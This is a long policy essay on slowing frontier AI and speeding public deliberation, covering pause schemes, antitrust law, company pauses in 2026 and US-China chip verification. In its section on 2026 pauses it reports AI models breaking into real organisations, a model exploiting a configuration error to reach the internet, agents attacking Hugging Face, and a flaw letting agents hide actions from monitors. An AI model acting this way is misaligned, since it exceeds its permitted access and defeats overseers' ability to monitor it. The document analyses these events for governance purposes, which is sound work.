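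Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result from 138 groups of three that had to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement, without knowing who the best candidate was. All three members voted for the best candidate in 52 of the 92 groups with GPT-5 (57%), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it (33%). The size of the effect is uncertain, and GPT-5 could have made the odds of success barely higher or about six times higher. The newer model may explain why this experiment succeeded where Alsobay's didn't, but the task, the group size and the facilitator's instructions also differed. The experiment didn't compare GPT-5 with a human facilitator.

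Participants don't always notice a benefit. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports a charity-allocation experiment in which average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and ratings of how far people felt heard were 4.4 with a facilitator and 4.5 without. Participants may already have been too content for a facilitator to add much. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from an algorithm based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

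These experiments moderately support the claim that AI can help a small group share what its members know. They are weaker evidence about public decisions, because a question such as whether hospitals should act on an AI's diagnosis has no correct answer that participants could find by pooling what they know. The groups in Córdova's experiment also sent about as many messages with AI as without it, so their decisions were better but not noticeably faster.

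### Minutes saved and months saved

The clearest time saving in the Habermas Machine study was in drafting, which took the machine seconds and the human mediators several minutes. People still had to write, read and rank. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on letting AI represent people in deliberation, argues that opinion mapping and AI mediation both speed up the mediator's work but leave participants with as much to do as before.

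AI could save much more effort in large groups, where no human could combine a thousand opinions in an afternoon. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The AI would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for all ten clusters together, and people could check the statement at every level. The 2024 experiments used groups of at most five people, so this design still needs to be tested.

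Even a very fast deliberation may do little to speed up a law. Suppose the assembly on AI in hospitals takes six months and the law takes another 17, the European average for laws that pass at first reading. Cutting the assembly to six weeks shortens the total by a fifth, from 23 months to about 18 and a half. Even an instantaneous assembly would leave 17 months. If the assembly instead advises a company that can change its own rules in two weeks, the same cut shortens the total by more than two thirds, from six and a half months to about two.

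Faster deliberation helps most where one body can decide quickly by itself. Ovadya proposes that institutions hold deliberations on fixed dates and choose the exact question shortly beforehand, which removes the delay between noticing a problem and recruiting people to discuss it. A parliament could go further and run its assembly while the committee drafts the bill, but it would have to be willing to rewrite the draft.

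### Who has to listen

Opponents can reply that the tools solve the easy part, because finding out what people would accept isn't the main obstacle if the institution with the power to decide can ignore the answer. Chwalisz criticises the developers' own experiments with public input on these grounds, since the companies choose the questions and the results don't bind them. She also asks whether a process can ever be genuine oversight when the organisation it is meant to govern commissions it. This criticism weakens Ovadya's proposal at the point where it saves the most time.

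Landemore answers that institutions often fail to listen because they can't cope with what they receive. France's Great National Debate of 2019 drew 1.5 million participants, and she argues that raw input on such a scale has overwhelmed politicians, who then ignored it. AI could condense it into something a minister can read in an evening. She also expects AI facilitators to be much cheaper than human ones, although she acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had shown them to be better. This is a good answer for an institution that wants to listen but lacks the staff, though it doesn't address the case of a minister who understands the recommendation and dislikes it.

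In that minister's case, defenders have to change the incentives as well as the tools. Ovadya wants the best assemblies to use the mass media to show the public how people like them reached their conclusions, which would make the advice more awkward to refuse. He also wants developers to set money aside for deliberations that meet agreed standards. Neither measure compels anyone to follow the advice, but a government can adopt the first and a company the second without waiting for its rivals.

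Some decisions still require more than one institution. Ovadya himself thinks the world will probably need some globally agreed policies on how developers build and release powerful AI systems. He thinks deliberation could help find the terms, and he sees some openness to it in China, parts of which have run deliberations before. But he considers getting authoritarian governments to take part an unsolved problem, and he concedes that AI is advancing far faster than the methods he hopes will govern it.

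## The case that neither works without the other, or before a crisis

The arguments so far assume that a country could pursue one strategy without the other. Some people think instead that slowing AI and speeding up deliberation depend on each other. Others think governments will not coordinate on AI at all until something goes badly wrong.

### Who decides when a pause ends?

In June 2026, Anthropic wanted a credible pause to specify what would trigger it, what would end it and who would adjudicate. All three invite disputes. Suppose developers agree to stop once an AI system can do most AI research without human help. The company whose system gets there first loses most by stopping, so it has a reason to contest the test. Later, somebody has to judge whether safeguards are good enough to resume, and a company that is ready to train its next model will want an earlier date than one that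 isn't. An adjudicator who works for either company won't convince the other.

Anthropic added that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would not create "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". Its own conduct in November illustrates this. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next flagship model (the longest and most expensive stage of building one) from November to January, UA.News reported. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic therefore decided when to pause, judges its own progress, and will decide when to resume. That can work for six weeks inside one company, but a competitor asked to accept the same limit would want somebody else to make those decisions.

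In the same week of June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and belong to democratic processes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented this as a different approach from Anthropic's. The two are more compatible than that suggests, since the agreement Anthropic wanted lacked an adjudicator and OpenAI wanted public institutions to adjudicate.

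But the institution OpenAI proposed could not have done it. Under its plan, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block anything. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The public would therefore be unable to enforce its decision about the pace, even though it had the right to make one.

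OpenAI's position has moved since. Within a week, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. By September the company wanted mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, its global affairs chief wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In late November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese edition of the same news report, they did not say what role government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the cap.

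Amodei's proposals that day come closer to meeting Anthropic's three conditions. Restrictions would start at a capability threshold set by a public authority and end once safeguards were adequate. A regulator could also extend the waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve the next one.

None of this clearly requires a citizens' assembly, though. A competent regulator might be enough. The biologists ended their moratorium by agreeing on safeguards mostly among themselves, and the pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after six months. So a short slowdown needs somebody with authority to run it, but probably not faster public deliberation.

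Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers to stop producing chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Unlike a short pause, one that long would require people to weigh the dangers they avoided against medicines that arrived late or never. Experts can inform that judgement, but they have no special authority to make it for everyone else, and voters who had no say in the pause could elect a government that ends it.

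### How far AI moves while people deliberate

Deliberation also seems to need a slowdown, because the systems under discussion may be obsolete by the time anyone acts. In the earlier example, an assembly on AI in hospitals was followed by a law that takes 17 months. If the task horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) over *T* months. The table compares a faster assembly with slower AI progress.

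| | Horizon doubles every 4 months | Horizon doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month assembly, then the law (23 months) | 54-fold | 7-fold |
| Six-week assembly, then the law (18.5 months) | 25-fold | 5-fold |

Speeding up the assembly roughly halves the growth before the law passes, while halving the rate of progress cuts it from 54-fold to 7-fold. If the trend holds, slowing AI would do more to keep the law up to date than faster deliberation would, but halving the pace of a whole industry is a much bigger request than shortening an assembly.

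Some decisions also stay relevant longer than others. Whether a patient is entitled to have a doctor review an AI's diagnosis is partly a question about responsibility, so the answer may hold for several generations of models. A list of the tests that a model must pass may be out of date within a single generation.

People can also deliberate before the decision is urgent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded to the July letter from AI company employees by proposing if-then rules for "pacing". Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would push it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The institute thinks concrete thresholds might help people compromise when they disagree about how fast AI will improve.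 This seems right, because somebody who expects no dangerous acceleration should also expect the thresholds never to apply. The rules would still need an adjudicator, who would have instructions written before the decision became urgent.

### When an assembly recommends slowing down

Suppose an assembly considers AI development as a whole and recommends slowing it, and the legislature agrees. If the country has no frontier developers, the frontier moves as before. If the country is the United States, Congress can bind American companies, but Chinese developers can continue, and the government has to decide how much of its lead to risk. Somebody still has to persuade China to slow down too, check that both countries comply, and keep the arrangement going. Deliberation is easy to coordinate because one institution can start it alone, but carrying out a recommendation to slow the world's frontier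 takes as much coordination as any other plan to do so.

Combining the two may even be harder to achieve, if slowing has to wait for the deliberation. In the earlier worked example, an institution had a 15% chance of adopting a faster process and heeding it, and six developers had a 53% chance of all complying with a slowdown. The chance of both is about 8%. A law would make compliance more likely than a voluntary promise does, but even if each developer had a 98% chance of complying, the chance of both would only reach 13%. People who want AI to slow down soon have good reason not to make the slowdown conditional on an assembly.

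Many other decisions about AI don't need a rival state's consent. OpenAI's June plan, for example, would have federal agencies keep unevaluated frontier systems off government devices and stop buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. A legislature can make developers pay for harm their systems cause in its territory, and a health authority can require a doctor's check in its own hospitals. These rules shape how people use AI and who pays when it fails. They affect the pace of development only indirectly, for instance if the prospect of large damages makes a developer more careful.

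Even these decisions can depend on other institutions. The nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's plan looks like a list of obligations but is a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". It lists the restriction on government purchases among the parts that depend on those prerequisites. An agency can hardly require evaluated models before anyone can evaluate them. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, which would reduce the states' freedom to act alone.

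A bill that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026 falls between the two kinds of decision. It would impose a moratorium on building new data centres until legislation protects the public from AI's dangers. Congress could pass it without asking China or the developers. But a banker quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* expects the capacity already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028. So a national legislature can slow its own industry, but in this case only after a delay, and it has no authority over data centres elsewhere.

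The mutual-dependence view is right about the pace of frontier development and mostly wrong about procurement, liability and local use. Even on the frontier, an assembly could act without waiting for other countries by recommending a law that slows domestic developers only if foreign ones verifiably slow down too. This is close to the condition under which Anthropic expects it would slow down. If the race is an assurance game, such a law would give the other side more reason to expect restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other side would still do better by racing, so the law's restrictions would not take effect.

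### Waiting for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the political economy of AI currently makes binding international coordination "close to impossible". The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential models and training. Smaller countries want access to the technology more than they want strict rules. Regulators also have far less to spend than developers. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which, according to the paper, is less than a major developer spends in a week.

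On this view, a severe shock could make a deal more likely, because it makes it harder to do nothing, concentrates authority and weakens the people who would otherwise block an agreement. The clearest success among the cases followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. All the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the losses spread, and central banks and finance ministries were already in place to respond. The crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and to the Basel III rules on bank capital.

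WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. COVID-19 was far worse and still produced hardly any lasting mechanisms for international cooperation. The World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything, governments competed for vaccines, and people disputed where the virus came from and which experts to believe.

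From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis mostly speeds up the use of institutions that already exist. They recommend preparing several things in advance:

- draft treaties with parts that governments can combine to suit the emergency, and agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks;
- AI safety institutes with a formal role in responding to crises, and emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts;
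- ways to shut down a dangerous model quickly;
- private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and joint exercises to practise using them.

The paper's example of a treaty prepared in advance is an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which was ready years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The example illustrates preparation well but fits poorly with the thesis that a crisis must come first, since the paper credits political alignment for the breakthrough and mentions no disaster. The biologists' moratorium also came before any known accident.

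The successes are also poor precedents for slowing AI. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, another of the paper's examples, led within five months to conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected, but these did not require anyone to build fewer reactors. Basel III made banks hold more capital, but governments had just rescued many of those banks and had unusual power over them. As after Chernobyl, a crisis might produce an international duty to report AI incidents long before a limit on training.

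### Haste and blame

A frightened government may also choose badly. The Institute for Progress warns that if serious harms appear, public pressure could lead to "ill-thought-out or even draconian" measures, such as a ban on AI data centres. Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call their approach second-best, acknowledge that past crises have not reliably produced good governance, and note that poorer countries had little say in the rules written after 2008.

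Rivalry may be the greater danger. The paper rates crises as least promising when people dispute their origins and blame can fall on one country, and an AI crisis could easily be like that. If an AI system disabled American banks and Washington suspected China, the incident would strengthen the case for racing. Timing is also a problem, because people who want to slow AI for fear of losing control of it want to act before the crisis that would create the political opening.

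A crisis is also a bad time for public deliberation. The authority that lets officials act within days also allows them to skip consultation, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves consider open multilateral dialogue too slow for an emergency. A government that wants its citizens' views on when to shut down an AI system would have to ask them before a crisis begins, while drafting the red lines and emergency powers.

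The events of 2026 partly test the crisis thesis. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Yet Nautilus reported that by November both governments had still refused to slow AI through regulation. Defenders of the thesis can answer that the July attack hit a few companies and did not harm the major powers equally, so it never met their conditions. That's fair, but they need to commit to those conditions in advance, because otherwise they could dismiss any crisis that fails to produce an agreement as too small.

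Elections can also create a chance to act. The Democrats' sweeping victory in November's midterms led investors to expect closer scrutiny of data centres. NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans said technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. The election and the poll give Congress a reason to act without a catastrophe, but they don't bind the Chinese government.

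## Can competing AI developers agree to slow down and keep to it?

Every week that a developer slows down alone, rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. Everyone, including the rivals that kept going, shares whatever safety the slowdown provides.

Developers have therefore tied their promises to what others do. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In a June 2026 pledge, Anthropic said it expects to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably do the same.

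A pledge like Anthropic's is easy to make because it requires nothing until every other leading developer holds back and somebody can check. If five rivals each had an independent 50% chance of holding back, the pledge would take effect about 3% of the time, and never if nobody could check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes it as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

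A conditional promise is sensible in an assurance game, but such promises can't start a pause by themselves. If six developers each promise to stop when the other five do, they all keep their word whether they stop together or never stop, so they need an agreed signal for when to stop.

### A pause with a trigger

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed a five-step scheme in which developers would pause when tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.

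1. Developers or outside organisations test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with similar models of their own.
4. The developer secures the failed model against theft, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards.
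5. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, this scheme stops work only when somebody finds a particular danger, and only on models like the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be and which models count as similar, and developers would fight over both. The third step requires the most of developers, because a company whose own tests went well has to stop too. It also has to restrict similar models it has already released, which is impossible if people have downloaded them.

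The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides that work can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
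| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett like it least, since one developer that refuses might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract adds penalties, but a company can pay the penalty and keep developing. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. If each company hired its own auditor instead, a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

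Part of the shared-auditor version now exists, because two of the main competitors work with the same auditor. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to do the job, ARC Evals, now called METR. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research have also examined OpenAI's internal systems. The third step is still missing, because neither company has publicly promised to stop when METR finds a danger at the other.

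### Why an agreement might be illegal

Such a promise could land both companies in court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, and condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might condemn a joint pause outright because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

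Safety might not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and that an industry could not argue that its own field was too dangerous for it. AI developers who agreed to pause would be making much the same argument. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient towards them, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

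The antitrust risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A company that pauses on its own initiative faces little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal contract to pause carries the most. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggested that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the risk. Felstead considers a shared auditor easier to defend but not safe, since one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

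The features that make a pause credible also make it easier to prosecute. A firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating would all help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. Developers could protect themselves by keeping their commitments vague, but then their rivals couldn't rely on those commitments.

How much does this really deter companies that might not want to pause anyway? The best evidence comes from a different problem. Chinese developers have been copying American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation, and the American companies would all gain by stopping it. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty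 and AI Security Collaboration*. If the law discourages cooperation that is plainly in the companies' interest, it probably discourages a pause as well. (The article's writers helped to develop a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in this view.)

### Ways to make a pause legal

Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that law, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and plaintiffs can't claim triple damages, but the law doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow, time-limited exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules.

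The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also act without Congress by reissuing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, although the answer often takes months.

The two agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI when Just Security covered the inquiry, some time after 23 July. Guidance would bind only the federal agencies, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

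A bipartisan bill that two senators and two representatives introduced on 23 July would go further. It would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI if they notify the Justice Department first and can prove that they acted in good faith, solely to address listed risks. These include weapons of mass destruction and losing the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. The bill would therefore cover something close to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but it would not obviously cover a slowdown meant to give the public time to decide what it wants, because that purpose isn't listed.

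In the cyber threat precedent, 20 months passed between agency guidance and a statute. If the task horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

A law requiring developers to pause would mostly remove the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal order isn't conspiring with anyone. It would also remove the need for developers to agree among themselves.

### What counted as a pause in 2026

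Companies' actions are better evidence than their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs for more capable models, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows the reasoning Kaplan gave for not stopping alone. It also shows that rivals can rely very little on a promise a company makes to itself, because they had no say when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

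Developers did hold back several times later that year, though news reports used "pause" for measures with different effects. Stopping training delays the next model. Limiting an existing model's tools, such as internet access, makes it less dangerous and less useful. Withholding a release keeps a model from customers, but its developer can still use it to help build the next one.

In August, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks while it tightened security and ran more tests. It restarted the run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. 80,000 Hours says the testers had told the company that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe.

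Anthropic also held back that summer, after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using some of its riskier training environments. The two leading companies therefore both held back at about the same time, but each was responding to its own accident, so this is weak evidence that either was following the other.

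OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it suspended both training and the internal use of its most capable models with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also barred internet access as one of the terms of the restart.

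METR and Redwood had also found weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If auditors with inside access can't yet confirm such fixes, rival developers have little reason to rely on them to verify a pause.

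None of OpenAI's rivals announced that it would stop too. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. That was also two days into OpenAI's pause. But a release mostly reflects earlier work, and outsiders cannot see what a company is training in a given week.

A developer can withhold a release for longer. Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to its Mythos model between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. In November the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

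### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

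The accord shows that rivals will sign the same document when the president asks and the terms require little of them. Musk's company, xAI, signed even though it had not joined the employees' letter in July. But the terms cover how each company supervises itself, and none of them limits how fast a company can develop AI.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei asked for such a limit in his November essay, and Anthropic took some first steps by itself. Its six-week delay in pre-training, more than the company would promise in February, is the most interesting case of restraint in 2026 because Amodei says no accident prompted it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks uses up half the lead.

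Outsiders have to take the delay on trust, though. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also says that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and takes this as a sign that the company really did postpone something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

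The delay is also small compared with the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year that included a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security, with more than a hundred to follow, and says it fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but safety research is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, so the company can end them when it likes.

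Häggström (2026) complains in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is absurdly short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level, so six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. The actual delay may be even shorter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but the paper's main point doesn't, and four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that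 Amodei said in September he hoped to gain.

The waiting period is one of Amodei's five principles for legislation. Companies would also have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start to train it, when they start to use it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power for deciding which models a regulator may block, but he proposes no numbers. He would apply the law only to frontier companies, let states impose stricter rules, and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doesn't know how to write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

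OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It proposed that developers prove their safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It would set these thresholds largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and it promised to publish its own progress on that measure.

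This overlaps with Amodei's capability thresholds and would give rivals some information about each other. But perplexity measures general ability, not the specific danger that Alaga and Schuett use as a trigger. A score that a company calculates for itself also won't reassure its competitors much. OpenAI's two principles include no waiting period, so they don't match Anthropic's 14-day one.

### What would settle it

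The events of 2026 are good evidence that a leading developer can pause some of its work for days or weeks and survive commercially. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though Tech Trenches notes that the stock was about to join a set of global indexes, which forces some funds to buy it. Most of the pauses followed accidents, and the companies chose when to end them.

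Nobody tried a joint slowdown, so there is much less evidence about whether one would work. The companies had no common trigger for slowing down and no penalty for carrying on, and they may have had no legal way to arrange either. Google's Gemini 4 releases can't show whether it would have joined in, because they came before Anthropic announced its delay in pre-training on 30 November. Google released four of these models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary hostile to Amodei's plan.

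A change in the law would help show whether developers are unwilling to make an agreement or afraid of the legal risk. If Congress passed the July bill and the companies still made no agreement, antitrust was probably never the main obstacle. Any developer could already ask the Justice Department to review a draft agreement, which would be a more convincing sign of intent than another essay. The hardest test is the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a developer whose own model had passed its tests would have to stop because a rival's had failed, let an auditor confirm that it had stopped, and stay stopped while its customers looked for alternatives.

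## Can the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other?

A law that made American developers slow down would have no force in China. Slowing all frontier AI development would require a deal between the two governments, and neither would rely on the other's word.

### Two draft agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone, has published a detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

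The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, though people could keep using existing models. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers have already exceeded the proposed limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

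Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. This number fits the training limits fairly well. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

The coalition would also ban some research into better algorithms, because they get more capability out of the same chips. It would impose export controls and sanctions on countries that stayed outside, and disrupt their projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that without this global enforcement, a deal between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

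They accept that their draft agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist, so they describe a way to add restrictions in stages until the full agreement is in force.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, starts later. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, they pause frontier development until 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

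Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Plan A would stop later, which would let the world use far more capable systems first and leave more time to develop ways of checking compliance. But by then, a government that wanted to cheat could staff a secret project with AIs that are as good at research as the best humans.

### Counting chips and watching what they do

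Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Tracking their location is much easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say visits to data centres could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed.

One proposal is to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. A cheating government wouldn't need one huge building, because many small sites can increasingly train one model together. New chips are easier to track because nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and intelligence agencies would have to find them through supply records, power consumption, informants and inspections.

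The small number of chip factories is also less reassuring if China makes its own chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was building its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind in chipmaking (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). American export controls make an agreement easier to check by keeping chips in fewer countries, but they also push China towards factories that only Beijing can open to inspectors.

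Checking how the chips are used is difficult because the same chip can run an existing model, which both plans allow, or train a new one. The table lists the main methods and how ready Scher and Thiergart judged them to be in November 2024.

| Method | What it checks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are still where they should be | Possible at once, given access |
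| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Slow data links out of each group of chips | Whether the group could join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared work | One version possible in under two years |
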